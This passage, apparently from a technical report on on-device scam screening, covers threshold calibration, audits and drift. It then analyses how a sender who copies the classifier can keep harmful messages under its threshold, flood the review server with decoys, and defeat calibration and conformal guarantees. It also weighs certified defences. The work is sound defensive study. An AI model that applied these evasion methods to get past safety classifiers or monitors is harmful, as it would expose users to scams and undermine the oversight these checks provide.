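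These results also give a rough estimate of the effect of precision alone. On MMLU-Pro, Llama-3.2-3B's most cautious threshold was apparently the one set for 4 bits at a temperature of 0.5, since the two gave the same 90.2% coverage in that setting. The most cautious threshold averaged 92.1% coverage across all three precisions at that temperature, so it must have averaged about 93% at 8 and 16 bits. Gemma-2-2B's most cautious threshold seems to have come from a higher precision, and it gave the 4-bit model 93.5% coverage.

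Precision alone moved coverage by about 3 points in these two models, and temperature probably caused most of the large drop on MMLU-Pro. But 3 points is a lot for a prefilter with a 5% limit on misses. At 4 bits, Llama needed a more cautious threshold and Gemma needed a less cautious one, so an operator can't tell in advance which way to adjust it.

The most cautious threshold for a prefilter is the lowest one. Suppose one build of the messaging service's classifier stretches every logit by 10%. That build needs a threshold of about 0.0063 to escalate the same messages as the original model does at 0.010. If the operator applies 0.0063 to every phone, those with the original model will escalate about 3,100 more messages per million, or 16% more than necessary.

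Pooling the calibration scores from all settings into one threshold is riskier. On MMLU-Pro, pooled thresholds gave the 4-bit models at a temperature of 0.5 only 68.6% coverage, because pooling guarantees only the average coverage over the mixture. An operator who pools scores from all phones could meet a 5% limit on misses overall while one type of phone misses 15%. Since a phone can report which build it runs, the operator can normally give each build its own threshold and use the most cautious one for phones whose build is unknown.

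### Recomputing the threshold or keeping the old one

Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Federated Language Models Under Bandwidth Budgets*, prove what each choice guarantees. In their system, several sites, such as hospitals, score possible answers using their own documents. Each site rounds its scores to a few bits and sends them to a central hub. The hub averages the scores and keeps every answer whose average meets a conformal threshold.

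If the calibration scores are rounded the same way as new scores, the coverage guarantee holds in full and compression affects only the size of the answer sets. Dubey and Huo compress scores rather than a model's weights, but the same argument applies to a compressed classifier. In their experiments, coverage with 8-bit scores stayed within 0.3 percentage points of coverage at full precision.

Keeping a threshold from before compression costs a limited amount of coverage. With a single site, the loss is at most

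f × σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rounding error and f is the highest density of the right answers' scores. The density f limits how many items can lie close enough to the threshold for the error to move them across it.

Suppose the density of the messaging service's scores for harmful messages never exceeds 15% per logit. An error with a standard deviation of 0.25 logits can then raise the miss rate by at most 3.75 percentage points, though the earlier estimate for normally distributed noise of that size was only 0.2 points. Dubey and Huo also note that when the scores have a smooth distribution, the change in coverage shrinks with the square of the rounding step.

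The theorem requires errors that average zero and don't depend on the score. Adding a random offset before rounding ensures this, but weight quantization can shift all the logits together. If every logit falls by 0.5, the same density allows up to 7.5 points of extra misses. An operator therefore has to measure the shift before relying on the bound.

Dubey and Huo also consider a threshold that stays in place after a model update. They compare each model with an ideal one that knows the true probabilities. Let D be the model's average log loss in excess of the ideal model's. For any fixed threshold, the two models' coverage differs by at most

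f × (D + √(2D)).

The bound for an update is the sum of the bounds for the old and new models. If f is 1 and D is 0.01 for both, each contributes 15 points, so the bound allows a loss of up to 30 points, which is far too loose for a 5% limit. The bound also averages over all items, so it hardly limits misses when harm is rare.

Recomputing the threshold is the better choice because the labels describe the messages and so stay valid for every build. The operator needs permission to keep the calibration messages, and developers must not train new builds on them.

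### One model file on different phones

A model file can also give different scores on different phones. *When NPUs Are Not Always Faster* (Li, Qi and Chen, 2026) explains that the program llama.cpp runs each operation in a language model on the phone's neural processing unit (NPU), a chip for machine learning, if the NPU supports it, and otherwise on the ordinary processor (CPU). The two chips may round numbers differently or add them in a different order.

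The runtime affects this division too. *ExecuTorch* (2026), which describes software for running PyTorch models on devices, compares runtimes on a Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra. One ran a whole model on the NPU, while llama.cpp's experimental NPU version may have sent some operations to the CPU. Many models crashed on another runtime, LiteRT, after it loaded its graphics processor (GPU) library. If an app responds to such a crash by switching to the CPU, the phone starts running a different build without any update.

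*Mobile AI Factory* (2026) directly compares the accuracy of small language models on a server GPU with that of the same models on a OnePlus 15. On the phone's CPU, the results for eight tasks differed from the server's by at most 0.0014. Spam detection differed most, by 0.016 on the CPU and 0.012 on the phone's GPU. The paper attributes this to its measure, the F1 score for spam alone, which a few messages near the decision boundary can change. It also describes the differences as about the size of chance variation.

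The phone's CPU and GPU results differed by at most 0.0041 on every task, so for spam detection they were closer to each other than to the server's. This is a reason to run calibration messages on real phones instead of a server that imitates them. But these are overall results at the models' usual decision boundary. They don't show how many messages would cross a threshold as low as 0.010, because messages that cross in opposite directions can cancel out.

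### When a build needs its own threshold

Any change to the model file, its precision, its score correction or its prompt requires a new threshold. If the same file runs on a different type of phone or a new version of the runtime, the operator can test whether the existing threshold still works.

Suppose the operator has set the threshold at the fifth-lowest score of 199 harmful messages, to be 95% confident of missing at most 5%. Four of the messages then score below it. The operator runs the same messages on the other phone. If at most four score below the threshold there, that phone can use it too. Its own fifth-lowest score is then at least as high as the threshold, so the shared threshold misses no more harmful messages than the phone's own would. If five or more score below it, the phone needs a lower threshold.

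A shared threshold can pass this test and still escalate more messages than necessary. To check, the operator runs both builds on 100,000 ordinary messages, which need no labels. At a 2% escalation rate, a build escalates about 2,000 of them. If the new phone escalates 2,300, giving it its own threshold could cut its load on the server by up to 13%. The operator can decide in advance how large a reduction, such as 5%, justifies maintaining another threshold.

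### Finding misses that nobody reviews

The server checks only escalated messages, so the operator never sees the harmful ones that the phones fail to escalate. If a new build scores more harmful messages below the threshold, the server will confirm fewer scams, which looks the same as a week in which fewer scams were sent.

Random audits can reveal the misses. With users' permission, the phones send the server some of the messages that they would otherwise have kept. Suppose the messaging service releases a better build, meant to cut the phones' misses from 100 a day to 50 while still escalating 20,000 messages. If it works, there are 50 harmful messages among the 980,000 that stay on the phones. The operator audits 5,000 of these messages a day, chosen at random, and finds on average

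5,000 × 50/980,000 = 0.26 misses a day,

or about one every four days. Finding 30 takes about 118 days. Even then, the 95% margin of error is about 36%, just enough to distinguish 50 misses a day from 100.

The audits also use a quarter of the server's capacity. If they replace the 5,000 lowest-scoring escalations, each of which has at least a 1% chance of being harmful, the server will fail to check at least 50 harmful messages a day on average. People also have to review every false flag. A server that wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000 produces about five false flags a day in the audits, or 20 for every real miss.

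Even this estimate may be too low. The server misses some harmful messages in the audits, particularly if it tends to miss the same kinds as the phones. Users who agree to share messages may also receive different scams than users who refuse. The operator can compare the two groups' escalation rates, but similar rates don't prove that the phones' misses are similar in both groups.

### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

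Misses are much more common just below the threshold than far below it, so the operator can audit more messages there. Each miss then counts according to its chance of selection:

estimated misses = sum of 1/q over the misses found,

where q is the probability that the phones selected that message for an audit. The table shows one way to divide the 5,000 daily audits, assuming that the new build's 50 misses fall as shown.

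| Score | Messages | Misses | Audits a day | Misses found a day | Each one counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0056 to 0.010 | 2,000 | 15 | 200 | 1.5 | 10 |
| 0.002 to 0.0056 | 3,000 | 10 | 200 | 0.67 | 15 |
| Below 0.002 | 975,000 | 25 | 4,600 | 0.12 | 212 |

The audits now find about 2.3 misses a day, nine times as many as before. The estimate of total misses reaches the same precision in about 67 days instead of 118. This gain is much smaller than ninefold because half the misses are still among the 975,000 lowest-scoring messages, where each miss found adds 212 to the estimate.

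Concentrating audits further near the threshold makes the estimated total less certain. With 1,000 audits a day in each of the upper two bands, the operator finds about 11 misses a day but needs 98 days to reach the same precision. This split helps the operator detect a shift in the scores quickly, since 30 misses turn up in three days, but it provides less information about scams that the model doesn't recognise at all.

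The operator can then estimate the miss rate. If the server confirms 855 harmful messages a day and catches 90% of those it receives, the phones escalate about 950 harmful messages a day. If the phones miss an estimated 50 more, the miss rate is 50/1,000, or 5%. Without the weights, the operator would badly underestimate the misses far below the threshold.

### Detecting drift

Drift is a change in the traffic after calibration. If harm becomes more common but the kinds of harm stay the same, the miss rate doesn't change. Suppose the number of harmful messages triples to 3,000 a day. The new build still misses 5% of them, which is now 150 a day. Escalations rise by about 1,900 a day, taking the total above the server's capacity. The scores also understate the risk, since a message with a score of 0.0019 now has a harm probability of about 0.0056. The operator should correct the scores for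 the new share of harmful messages and recalculate the cost threshold.

New content can raise the miss rate without changing the escalations or the server's confirmations. If a new scam sends 100 messages a day and all of them score below 0.002, the phones' miss rate rises from 5% to almost 14%. Only audits, user reports or another outside source can reveal this.

Several alarms are therefore necessary. The usual values below are for the new build.

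| Signal | Usual value | Likely cause of a change |
|---|---|---|
| One build's escalation rate compared with the others' on the same day | stable difference | scores have shifted on that build |
| Escalation rate on all builds | 2% | more harm, or harmless messages that resemble it |
| Share of escalations that the server confirms | 4.3% | a rise suggests more harm, a fall suggests more false alarms |
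| Misses found in audits below 0.002 | 3.5 in 30 days | a new scam that the model doesn't recognise |
| Messages without a score | almost none | crashes or unsupported hardware |

Comparing builds on the same day removes the effect of changes that affect every build, such as a holiday rush of delivery notices. A build on a tenth of the phones escalates about 2,000 messages a day, with a standard deviation of about 45 from chance. An alarm set at three standard deviations goes off when the rate changes by about 7%. In the earlier example, quantization that shrank every logit by 10% raised escalations by more than 17%, so the operator would notice on the first day. With 50 builds, such alarms go off by chance about once a week. Real traffic varies more than chance predicts because scams arrive in batches, so the operator should set the final limits from past data.

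Audits take longer to give a warning. By chance alone, they would find nine scam messages below 0.002 within 30 days only about 1% of the time. If the new scam sent 100 messages a day, the audits would find nine in about two weeks, after more than 1,000 had got through. The operator then has to add the new scam to the calibration set and compute a lower threshold. If the lower threshold would overload the server, the model needs further training.

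### Carrying a threshold over to a new kind of input

A service may also extend its prefilter from text messages to emails or other formats. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a threshold still works after such a change. They trained a guard model with 600 million parameters on 1,000 safety cases, most of which appeared in several formats, including user prompts, conversations and logs of AI agents using tools.

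Part of the training moved the model's confidence on each example toward the average probability it gave the right label on other versions of the same case. The training penalised confidence above this target twice as heavily as confidence below it. For example, if the model recognised a scam in a conversation but missed it in a log of the same case, it learned to be less confident about the conversation.

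Pham and colleagues then chose a confidence threshold on development data so that the model decided at least 80% of cases itself and escalated the rest. They applied it to three benchmarks with unfamiliar log formats or safety policies, and did the same for a version without the confidence training. F1 in the table covers only the cases the model decided itself.

| Benchmark | Passed on, without training | Passed on, with training | F1, without training | F1, with training |
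|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 66% | 27% | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| PolicyGuardBench | 58% | 22% | 79.9% | 67.2% |
| DynaBench | 59% | 24% | 85.4% | 82.3% |

Without confidence training, a second stage built to handle 20% of cases would have received about 60%. Confidence training brought that share much closer to 20%, though it was still above 20% on every benchmark. Ordinary temperature scaling, fitted on the familiar formats, left an expected calibration error (ECE) of 12% to 22% on the new benchmarks, compared with 6% to 10% for confidence training.

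The trained model's F1 was lower because it decided many more cases, including harder ones. On PolicyGuardBench, its F1 was 64.8% on all cases and only 67.2% on those it kept, so escalating the least confident fifth removed few of its errors. The carried-over threshold limited the escalation workload much better than it ensured accuracy on the cases the model kept.

Pham and colleagues measured the model's confidence in whichever answer it gave, so their results don't give the miss rate of a prefilter that escalates anything with a raised harm score. An operator who adds email to the messaging service should collect harmful emails and use them to compute a separate threshold for email. Until the operator has enough harmful emails, it can offer the email check to a small group of users and have the server examine every email they agree to share.

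## Whether an attacker with the weights can stay under the threshold

Anyone who owns a phone can copy the classifier on it, so one objection to on-device screening is that an attacker with the weights can write harmful messages that score just under any fixed threshold. This objection depends on four premises. The first two, that the attacker can compute the score and that they know the threshold or can find it, are usually true. Whether the third is true, that the attacker can change a message without spoiling its purpose, depends on the content. The fourth, that the recipients' phones run the build the attacker copied, is often false, but this hinders the attacker little if all the builds come from one model.

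### Whose phone computes the score

The objection is about senders, whose messages are scored on the recipient's phone. A scammer doesn't control that phone, so the scam has to score below its threshold to avoid escalation.

An on-device check can work only if the phone's owner wants it, because the owner can otherwise switch it off, as a test version of Chrome allowed, or use an app without it. Even a threshold of zero doesn't help, because a check that never runs escalates nothing. The same problem arises when a service screens what people send from their own phones, or when sender and recipient both want a message to get through, as in a trade in illegal images.

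### Computing the score and finding the threshold

A phone needs the model file, the runtime and any prompt to score a message, so an attacker can copy all three. The attacker doesn't need the score correction, because temperature scaling and Platt scaling don't change how messages rank. The wording with the lowest logit also has the lowest corrected score.

An attacker can also change a model's confidence without having the weights. In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) altered images to change a classifier's confidence but not its chosen label. In their main experiments, the attacker could only submit images and read the scores. Lowering the confidence of ResNet-50, an image classifier, took a median of about 43 queries per image on CIFAR-100.

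Having the weights makes an attack stronger. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, used one model to check another's answers to questions about images. Without an attack, the checker's AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones averaged 0.655. It fell to 0.480 when the attacker could read the checker's scores, and to 0.287 when the attacker had its weights, which means wrong answers usually scored higher than right ones.

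The threshold is normally on the phone as well, since the phone has to apply it. But a sender doesn't need to know it, because a lower score is less likely to reach the threshold, wherever it is set. Knowing the threshold only helps the sender choose the most persuasive wording that still gets through. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (Bao, Dang and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes an attack on conformal prediction that needs neither the threshold nor the error rate the defender chose.

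### Changing a message without spoiling it

For any harmful message x, let V(x) be all the versions of it that would still serve the sender's purpose. The lowest usable score is

m(x) = min s(v) over all v in V(x),

where s(v) is the score of version v. A sender can beat a fixed threshold t with this message exactly when m(x) < t. Suppose that a scammer has four versions of a fake rental offer.

| Version | Score | Still brings in money |
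|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | yes |
| 2 | 0.03 | yes |
| 3 | 0.007 | yes |
| 4 | 0.001 | no |

The lowest usable score is 0.007, so this scam gets past the current threshold of 0.010. It would not get past the cost threshold of 0.0056, but at that threshold the phones would escalate 4,000 more messages a day than the server can check.

The claim about "any fixed threshold" is therefore too strong. A threshold of zero escalates everything, and some harmful content can't work without the features that give it away. A scam, for example, has to ask for something, such as money or a password. But such a feature protects users only if the model responds to it and harmless messages seldom share it. Landlords also ask for deposits, and if pruning has left rental scams with the same scores as ordinary messages about flats, any threshold that lets those messages through also lets the scams through unchanged.

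Most evidence on how far an attacker can move a score comes from images. Khanmohammadi and colleagues limited the change in each pixel to 8/255 of its range, which was visible on close inspection in a minority of images. Text has no equivalent of faint pixel noise, because a reader sees every changed word, but a scammer can rewrite the whole message, a far larger change than any pixel limit allows. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested attacks on the confidence that language models state in words. The attacks raised GPT-4's expected calibration error (ECE) in most cases. None of these results shows how many scams would still persuade anyone after the changes.

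Small changes also fail to reverse the decision on some items. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested an attacker who could see only whether the checking model accepted an answer, and the attacker reversed the model's decision on about half of the items. For the strongest checker, scores were 0.335 from the decision boundary on average where the attack failed, compared with 0.047 where it succeeded. A harmful message that scores far above the threshold is therefore probably harder to disguise, at least for a sender who doesn't have the weights and can make only small changes.

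### When the recipient's phone runs another build

A sender tests messages on one copy of the model, but recipients may have other builds. If the builds differ only by random noise of 0.25 logits, as in the earlier example, a message that scores half a logit below the threshold on the sender's copy will rarely reach it on another build. With a threshold of 0.010, half a logit below is a score of about 0.006, so the sender needs only slightly safer wording.

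A systematic difference requires a larger margin. In a build that shrinks every logit by 10%, the same message would score almost exactly 0.010. But the sender can copy that build too and test the message on both.

Attacks carry over less well between separately trained models. Obadinma and colleagues altered images to lower the confidence of a vision transformer (ViT) and then showed them to a ResNet. The ResNet's average confidence fell from 92% to 78% with one attack and 73% with another, whereas an attack aimed directly at the ResNet lowered it to 47%. Khanmohammadi and colleagues found that their altered images did not transfer from one model to another, which is one reason a separately trained server model remains useful.

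### How fixed thresholds performed under attack

Khanmohammadi and colleagues also ran an experiment that resembles an attack on a prefilter. They used four models with 2 to 12 billion parameters and three sets of questions about images. A gate accepted answers with confidence above a threshold and rejected the rest. They set the threshold to accept 10% of wrong answers on unaltered images and kept it fixed. The attacker had the model's weights but could alter only the image, and had to keep the model's answer exactly the same.

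In the worst of the 12 combinations of model and question set, 84.8% of the wrong answers that the gate had rejected passed after the attack, even though the attack targeted a different measure of the model's confidence from the one the gate used. When the attack targeted the gate's own measure, in every combination the accepted answers were less accurate than the full set of answers, so using the gate was worse than having no gate.

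The 84.8% is more relevant to a prefilter than the loss of accuracy, because the latter also reflects lower confidence in correct answers, and people who send harmless messages have no reason to attack their own scores. The attacker in this experiment knew which answers were wrong, which is realistic here because a scammer knows which messages are scams.

Training the confidence measure to resist attack didn't solve the problem. In one case, stronger training raised its AUROC under attack from 0.061 to 0.385, still worse than chance, and lowered its AUROC on unaltered images from 0.865 to 0.629. This training changed only a small add-on that reads the model's internal values, so retraining the whole model might work better.

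A scammer often only needs to raise the model's confidence in a label it already gives. A scam with a score of 0.05 is already labeled "harmless" with 95% confidence, and raising that confidence above 99% takes the score under the threshold of 0.010. Obadinma and colleagues studied attacks that raise confidence without changing the label. On CIFAR-100, these attacks raised the ResNet's average confidence from 91.6% to 99.6%, but the ViT's only from 88.2% to 97.4%.

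Raising confidence also took more queries than lowering it. For images that started at about 90% confidence, a ten-point increase took an average of 37 queries on the ResNet and 884 on the ViT, compared with 9 and 20 for a ten-point decrease. Smaller models took fewer queries than larger ones of the same type, but their calibration wasn't consistently worse after the attack. The study didn't include compressed models.

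### Why a cluster under the threshold is weak evidence

Senders are safer using a wording that scores far below the threshold if they can find one that works equally well, especially when recipients have different builds. Evasion therefore may not produce a cluster of messages just below the threshold.

Even senders who stop there would be hard to notice. On a typical day, 4,000 messages score between 0.0056 and 0.010. An extra 100 scams would raise that to 4,100, but chance alone gives the daily count a standard deviation of about 63, and real traffic varies more.

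Clusters can also form without an attacker. If the phones return 8-bit scores, about 3,500 messages a day share the score 0.0078, the highest possible score below the threshold. A company that sends the same delivery notice to thousands of customers can also create a cluster. A new cluster is a good reason to audit more messages in that band, but someone may be evading the check even if no cluster appears.

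More elaborate detectors have a similar weakness. Obadinma and colleagues tested three on CIFAR-100. The detectors' AUROCs were 0.90 to 1.00 against ordinary attacks made by querying the model, but only 0.52 to 0.78 against attacks that only raised confidence. The detectors did better when the attacker used the weights, at 0.89 to 0.97, but those attacks weren't designed to evade them. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) notes that detectors which look convincing against fixed attacks often fail once the attacker knows about them. If the detector runs on the phone, the attacker can copy it along with the classifier.

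### Why calibration gives no protection

Calibration describes how often ordinary messages with a given score are harmful, and an attacker can change that rate without changing the model. Of the 4,000 messages scored between 0.0056 and 0.010, about 30 are harmful, or 0.75%. If scammers add 100 messages in that range, about 130 of 4,100 are harmful, or 3.2%. The scores then understate the risk by a factor of about four.

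No correction that preserves the order of the scores can fix this, because messages in the band are now riskier than those with a score of 0.012 but would still get lower scores.

Experiments confirm that good calibration can disappear under attack. When Obadinma and colleagues lowered the ResNet's confidence on CIFAR-100, its ECE rose from 0.052 to 0.540, while its accuracy stayed at 88.1%. They also tried the most damaging combination, lowering confidence in correct answers and raising it in wrong ones. With accuracy q and K classes, this can raise ECE to at most

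q(1 − 1/K) + (1 − q) = 1 − q/K,

because confidence in a correct answer can't fall below 1/K without changing the label. Temperature scaling gave an ECE of 0.034 before this attack and 0.643 after it. The best result on that network was 0.218, from a correction that the researchers designed to move low confidences back up. That correction would do nothing against a scammer who makes the model more confident that a message is harmless.

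Later work has similar findings. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) extends attacks on calibration to graph neural networks, which classify items using the links between them. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) tested models that had low ECE on clean pages. On pages with injected content, their ECE ranged from 6.9% to 52.8% across eight combinations of model and attack, and was above 38% in six of them.

*CalCErt* (Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues, 2026) estimates a limit on this damage for small changes in 11 medical image tasks. On images similar to the training data, the measured calibration error stayed within the limit in 90% to 99% of score bins. The limit isn't strict because the method only approximates how sensitive the model is to each image. It also doesn't apply to a message that someone has rewritten.

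### Why conformal guarantees fail too

A conformal guarantee holds only if a new harmful message is equally likely to have any rank among the calibration messages. A sender who looks for messages that score low makes the lowest ranks much more likely, so the guarantee no longer holds.

An attacker can stay under the threshold even without the weights. Suppose the phones miss exactly 5% of harmful messages, and a scammer writes 59 of them and sends only the one with the lowest score. If the scores are independent, the chance that this message falls below the threshold is 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or about 95%. Versions of a single scam are not independent, so the real chance may be much lower, but the 5% guarantee no longer applies to a message chosen this way.

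Calibrating on attacked inputs restores the guarantee in principle, but the resulting label sets can be too large to be useful. In *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024) tested three conformal methods on attacked images with a 90% coverage target. All three had good coverage, but their label sets grew from an average of 1.03 labels to nearly all 10 on CIFAR-10, and from 2.39 to nearly all 100 on CIFAR-100. A prefilter calibrated this way would escalate almost everything. Models trained on attacked images did better, with sets of about 2.5 labels on CIFAR-10 and 14 on CIFAR-100 under a strong attack.

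Coverage held in those tests because the calibration images had undergone the same attack as the test images, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation. An operator doesn't know in advance what attackers will do. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, examined what happens when the two attacks differ in strength. If coverage may differ from its target by up to β, their approximation for small changes gives a range of tolerable attack strengths with width

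β / (G × g),

where G measures how fast the model's score changes with the input and g is the density of scores at the threshold. Calibrating against a stronger attack moves this range upwards but doesn't widen it. An operator who assumes too weak an attack misses more harmful messages than promised, and one who assumes too strong an attack escalates more harmless ones than necessary.

Robust conformal methods, such as those in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) and *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025), keep their coverage guarantee for any change to the input up to a fixed size.

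### Flooding the second stage

An attacker can also use up the server's capacity by sending harmless messages that score above the threshold. These are easier to write than disguised scams because they don't have to persuade anyone, and the attacker doesn't need to know the threshold to write them.

Suppose someone sends the messaging service 5,000 such decoys a day. The phones now escalate 25,000 messages, but the server can check only 20,000. If it picks them at random, it checks 720 of the 900 harmful messages and catches 648, down from 810 when it could check them all. Checking the highest-scoring messages first reduces the loss, but the decoys still displace the 5,000 genuine messages with the lowest scores, at least 50 of which are harmful.

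An operator who resets the threshold each day to escalate 2% of messages may not notice the decoys, because they raise the threshold while the escalation rate stays at 2%. The human review tier is even more exposed. Its boundary limits ordinary harmless messages to about 100 a day, but that guarantee doesn't cover decoys. Adding 1,000 decoys a day would give reviewers eleven times as many false alarms as planned.

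*Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks on systems that send each input either to a main model or to one of several experts. A separate model, trained after the others, decides where each input goes, and the attacks try to mislead it by making small changes to the inputs. The table shows the accuracy of the final answers on CIFAR-100 with three simulated experts, one of them weak.

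| Attack | Standard system | With the proposed defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 67.0% |
| Send inputs to the wrong place | 17.2% | 49.8% |
| Send inputs to the first expert | 54.4% | 62.4% |
| Send inputs to the second expert | 45.4% | 62.1% |
| Send inputs to the weak expert | 13.4% | 64.8% |

The defence, called SARD, penalises the allocating model during training if small changes to an input alter its scores. This lowered accuracy by 5.8 percentage points when there was no attack. It reduced performance less on two other tasks. When the task was predicting house prices, attacks raised the standard system's error from 0.17 to as much as 0.41, while SARD's error never exceeded 0.18. When the task was finding objects in photographs, the worst attack cut the standard system's score from 44.4 to 9.7 and SARD's from 43.9 to 39.0.

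Montreuil and colleagues warn that attackers could overload an expert, or profit by sending inputs to an accomplice who is paid for each one. But they measured the quality of the answers, so their results are more direct evidence of misdirection than of overload. SARD also protects only against small changes to an existing input, while an attacker who floods the messaging service can write decoys from scratch.

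## What still works against an attacker with the weights

Every defence against a sender who can compute the score depends on that sender being limited in some other way. A safety margin works if rewording can lower the score only by a limited amount, and random audits work if the sender has to send many messages. An operator can compare defences by what they assume about senders and by how many of the server's 20,000 daily checks they use.

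### The price of a safety margin

If senders can lower a harmful message's logit by at most Δ, the operator can cancel the effect by lowering the threshold by Δ. Any harmful message that would have reached the old threshold undisguised still reaches the new one when disguised, so the miss rate doesn't rise. However, the phones also escalate every harmless message whose logit falls between the two thresholds.

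Suppose a classifier's logits for harmless messages follow a normal distribution with mean −4 and standard deviation 2, and the initial threshold escalates 2% of them.

| Δ | Threshold (logit) | Harmless messages escalated | Escalations per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 2% | 20,000 |
| 1 | −0.89 | 6.0% | 60,000 |
| 2 | −1.89 | 14.6% | 146,000 |
| 4 | −3.89 | 48% | 479,000 |

The number of escalations rises steeply as the margin widens because the threshold moves towards the bulk of the harmless messages. The size of the increase depends on how the scores are distributed. In the messaging service, lowering the threshold from 0.010 to 0.002 gives a margin of 1.6 logits and raises escalations from 20,000 to 30,000 a day, whereas the same margin in the table's example would require more than 100,000. The operator can measure the increase directly by counting the unlabelled messages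 that score between the old and new thresholds.

Finding Δ is harder. Testers with access to the weights can rewrite known scams and measure how far the logit falls, but a more skilled attacker may lower it further. The fake rental offer described earlier went from a score of 0.40 to 0.007, a drop of about 4.5 logits, and still made money. A margin that large would put the service's threshold at about 0.0001, a tenth of the average harm rate. A margin is therefore practical against light editing and differences between builds, but probably not against a scammer who writes a new message from scratch.

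### Proving how far a score can move

Robust conformal prediction replaces the guess about Δ with a proven bound, provided that the attacker changes the input by no more than a fixed amount r. For each harmful calibration message, software computes a lower bound on the message's score after any such change. The operator ranks these bounds instead of the scores and, as in the ordinary method, sets the threshold at the k-th lowest.

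With 199 harmful messages and k = 10, the lower bound for a new harmful message has a 5% chance of falling below the threshold. The message's score after an attack can't be less than that bound, so the phones miss it at most 5% of the time. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) proves this result and also describes a version in which the device, at the time of use, computes the highest score within distance r of the input it received and compares that with the ordinary threshold. The first version suits phones better because they only have to compare a score with a number.

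Researchers have three main ways to bound the score. One is verification software, which starts with the range of possible values for each part of the input and works through the network layer by layer to compute a range that must contain the output. Jeary and colleagues needed about half a second per image for a small network and about seven seconds for a larger one, which is acceptable for a few hundred calibration items. But for large networks, exact verification is infeasible, and faster approximate verification gives ranges too wide to be useful.

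Smoothing changes the score itself. The software adds random noise to many copies of the input, with standard deviation σ, and averages the copies' scores. Two similar inputs produce largely overlapping clouds of noisy copies, so their averages can't differ much. If the average is p, then after any change of size r it is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ is the normal distribution function used earlier and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With r equal to half of σ, a threshold of 0.010 on the averaged score has to fall to about 0.0024. More noise reduces the required drop but makes it harder for the model to tell inputs apart.

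Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, found a flaw in the first method of this kind. It treated the average over a limited number of copies as exact. Their correction allows for an error of

√(ln(1/β) / 2N),

where N is the number of copies and β is the accepted chance of a larger error. With 1,024 copies and β at 0.001, the allowance is 0.058. A prefilter with a threshold of 0.010 would have to escalate everything, because its threshold is smaller than the allowance.

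*Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) avoids this problem by counting copies instead of averaging scores. In a prefilter, its rule would escalate a message if, say, at least 60% of its noisy copies reach some threshold. To allow for changes of half of σ, the operator uses the same formula to lower the required share from 60% to about 40%, then adds a small allowance for the limited number of copies. The phone now estimates a share near one half, which takes only a modest number of copies.

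The method used about 150 copies per image, where earlier methods used up to 10,000, but the paper still describes it as computationally intensive. Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 can take 2.5 seconds to produce its first word on a phone. At that speed, 150 runs would take over six minutes for one message.

In the third approach, developers build the network so that its score can change by at most L per unit of change in the input. A change of size r then moves the score by at most L × r. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* uses such networks, which need no extra runs. But developers have to train the classifier with this restriction from the start, and the usual guarantees don't cover networks built on attention, the mechanism in most language models.

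### What the proofs cost and what they cover

Jeary and colleagues compared several methods on attacked CIFAR-10 images with a 90% coverage target. As before, larger label sets represent more escalations.

| Method | Coverage under attack | Average labels per set, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 87.8% | 1.7 |
| Smoothing, with Yan and colleagues' correction | 100% | 10.0 |
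| The same, with rescaled scores | 98.3% | 8.4 |
| Verification for each new image | 98.6% | 4.5 |
| Verification at calibration only | 99.5% | 5.0 |

The corrected smoothing method met its guarantee by including every label in its prediction sets. Rescaling the scores, another of Yan and colleagues' proposals, helped somewhat, but the results varied widely with the choice of data. Verification did better but still more than doubled the size of the sets. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski report that their newer smoothing method gives sets half as large as verification does for changes of the same size, so the table doesn't show the best smoothing can do.

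On ImageNet, which has 1,000 possible labels, the networks with a built-in limit gave sets of 111 labels on average and took 0.012 seconds per image. A smoothing method from *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) returned all 1,000 labels and took 7.9 seconds. In this test, the method used only 1,024 copies per image, a tenth of the number Zargarbashi and colleagues had used.

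Even with these drawbacks, the protection covered only very small changes. Jeary and colleagues limited the change to a distance of 0.03 across the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker spreads the change evenly, each value moves by about a seventh of one brightness step out of 255. The attacks on image models described earlier could change each pixel value by eight such steps, a distance of 1.74 on an image this size and nearly 60 times the limit.

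Qian and Xing mention a preliminary trial in which the first smoothing method failed to keep its coverage under changes of eight steps. Their remedy, calibrating on attacked images, can allow for changes that large, but they tested it with a single-step attack. A more thorough attack might lower coverage further.

Certificates also exist for text, with a similar limit. *S-GBT* (2026) and *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) aim to guarantee that a classifier's answer stays the same when an attacker replaces any words with near-synonyms. If each word in a 20-word message has eight permitted substitutes, the guarantee has to cover about 12 quintillion versions. It doesn't cover adding, removing or moving words, so it doesn't apply when a scammer writes a new sentence with the same purpose.

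*CluCERT* (2025) limits the number of changed words instead. Its method classifies a message from random selections of its words. If a selection contains none of the changed words, the result can't change. With n words, d of them changed and s selected, the probability of this is

C(n − d, s) / C(n, s),

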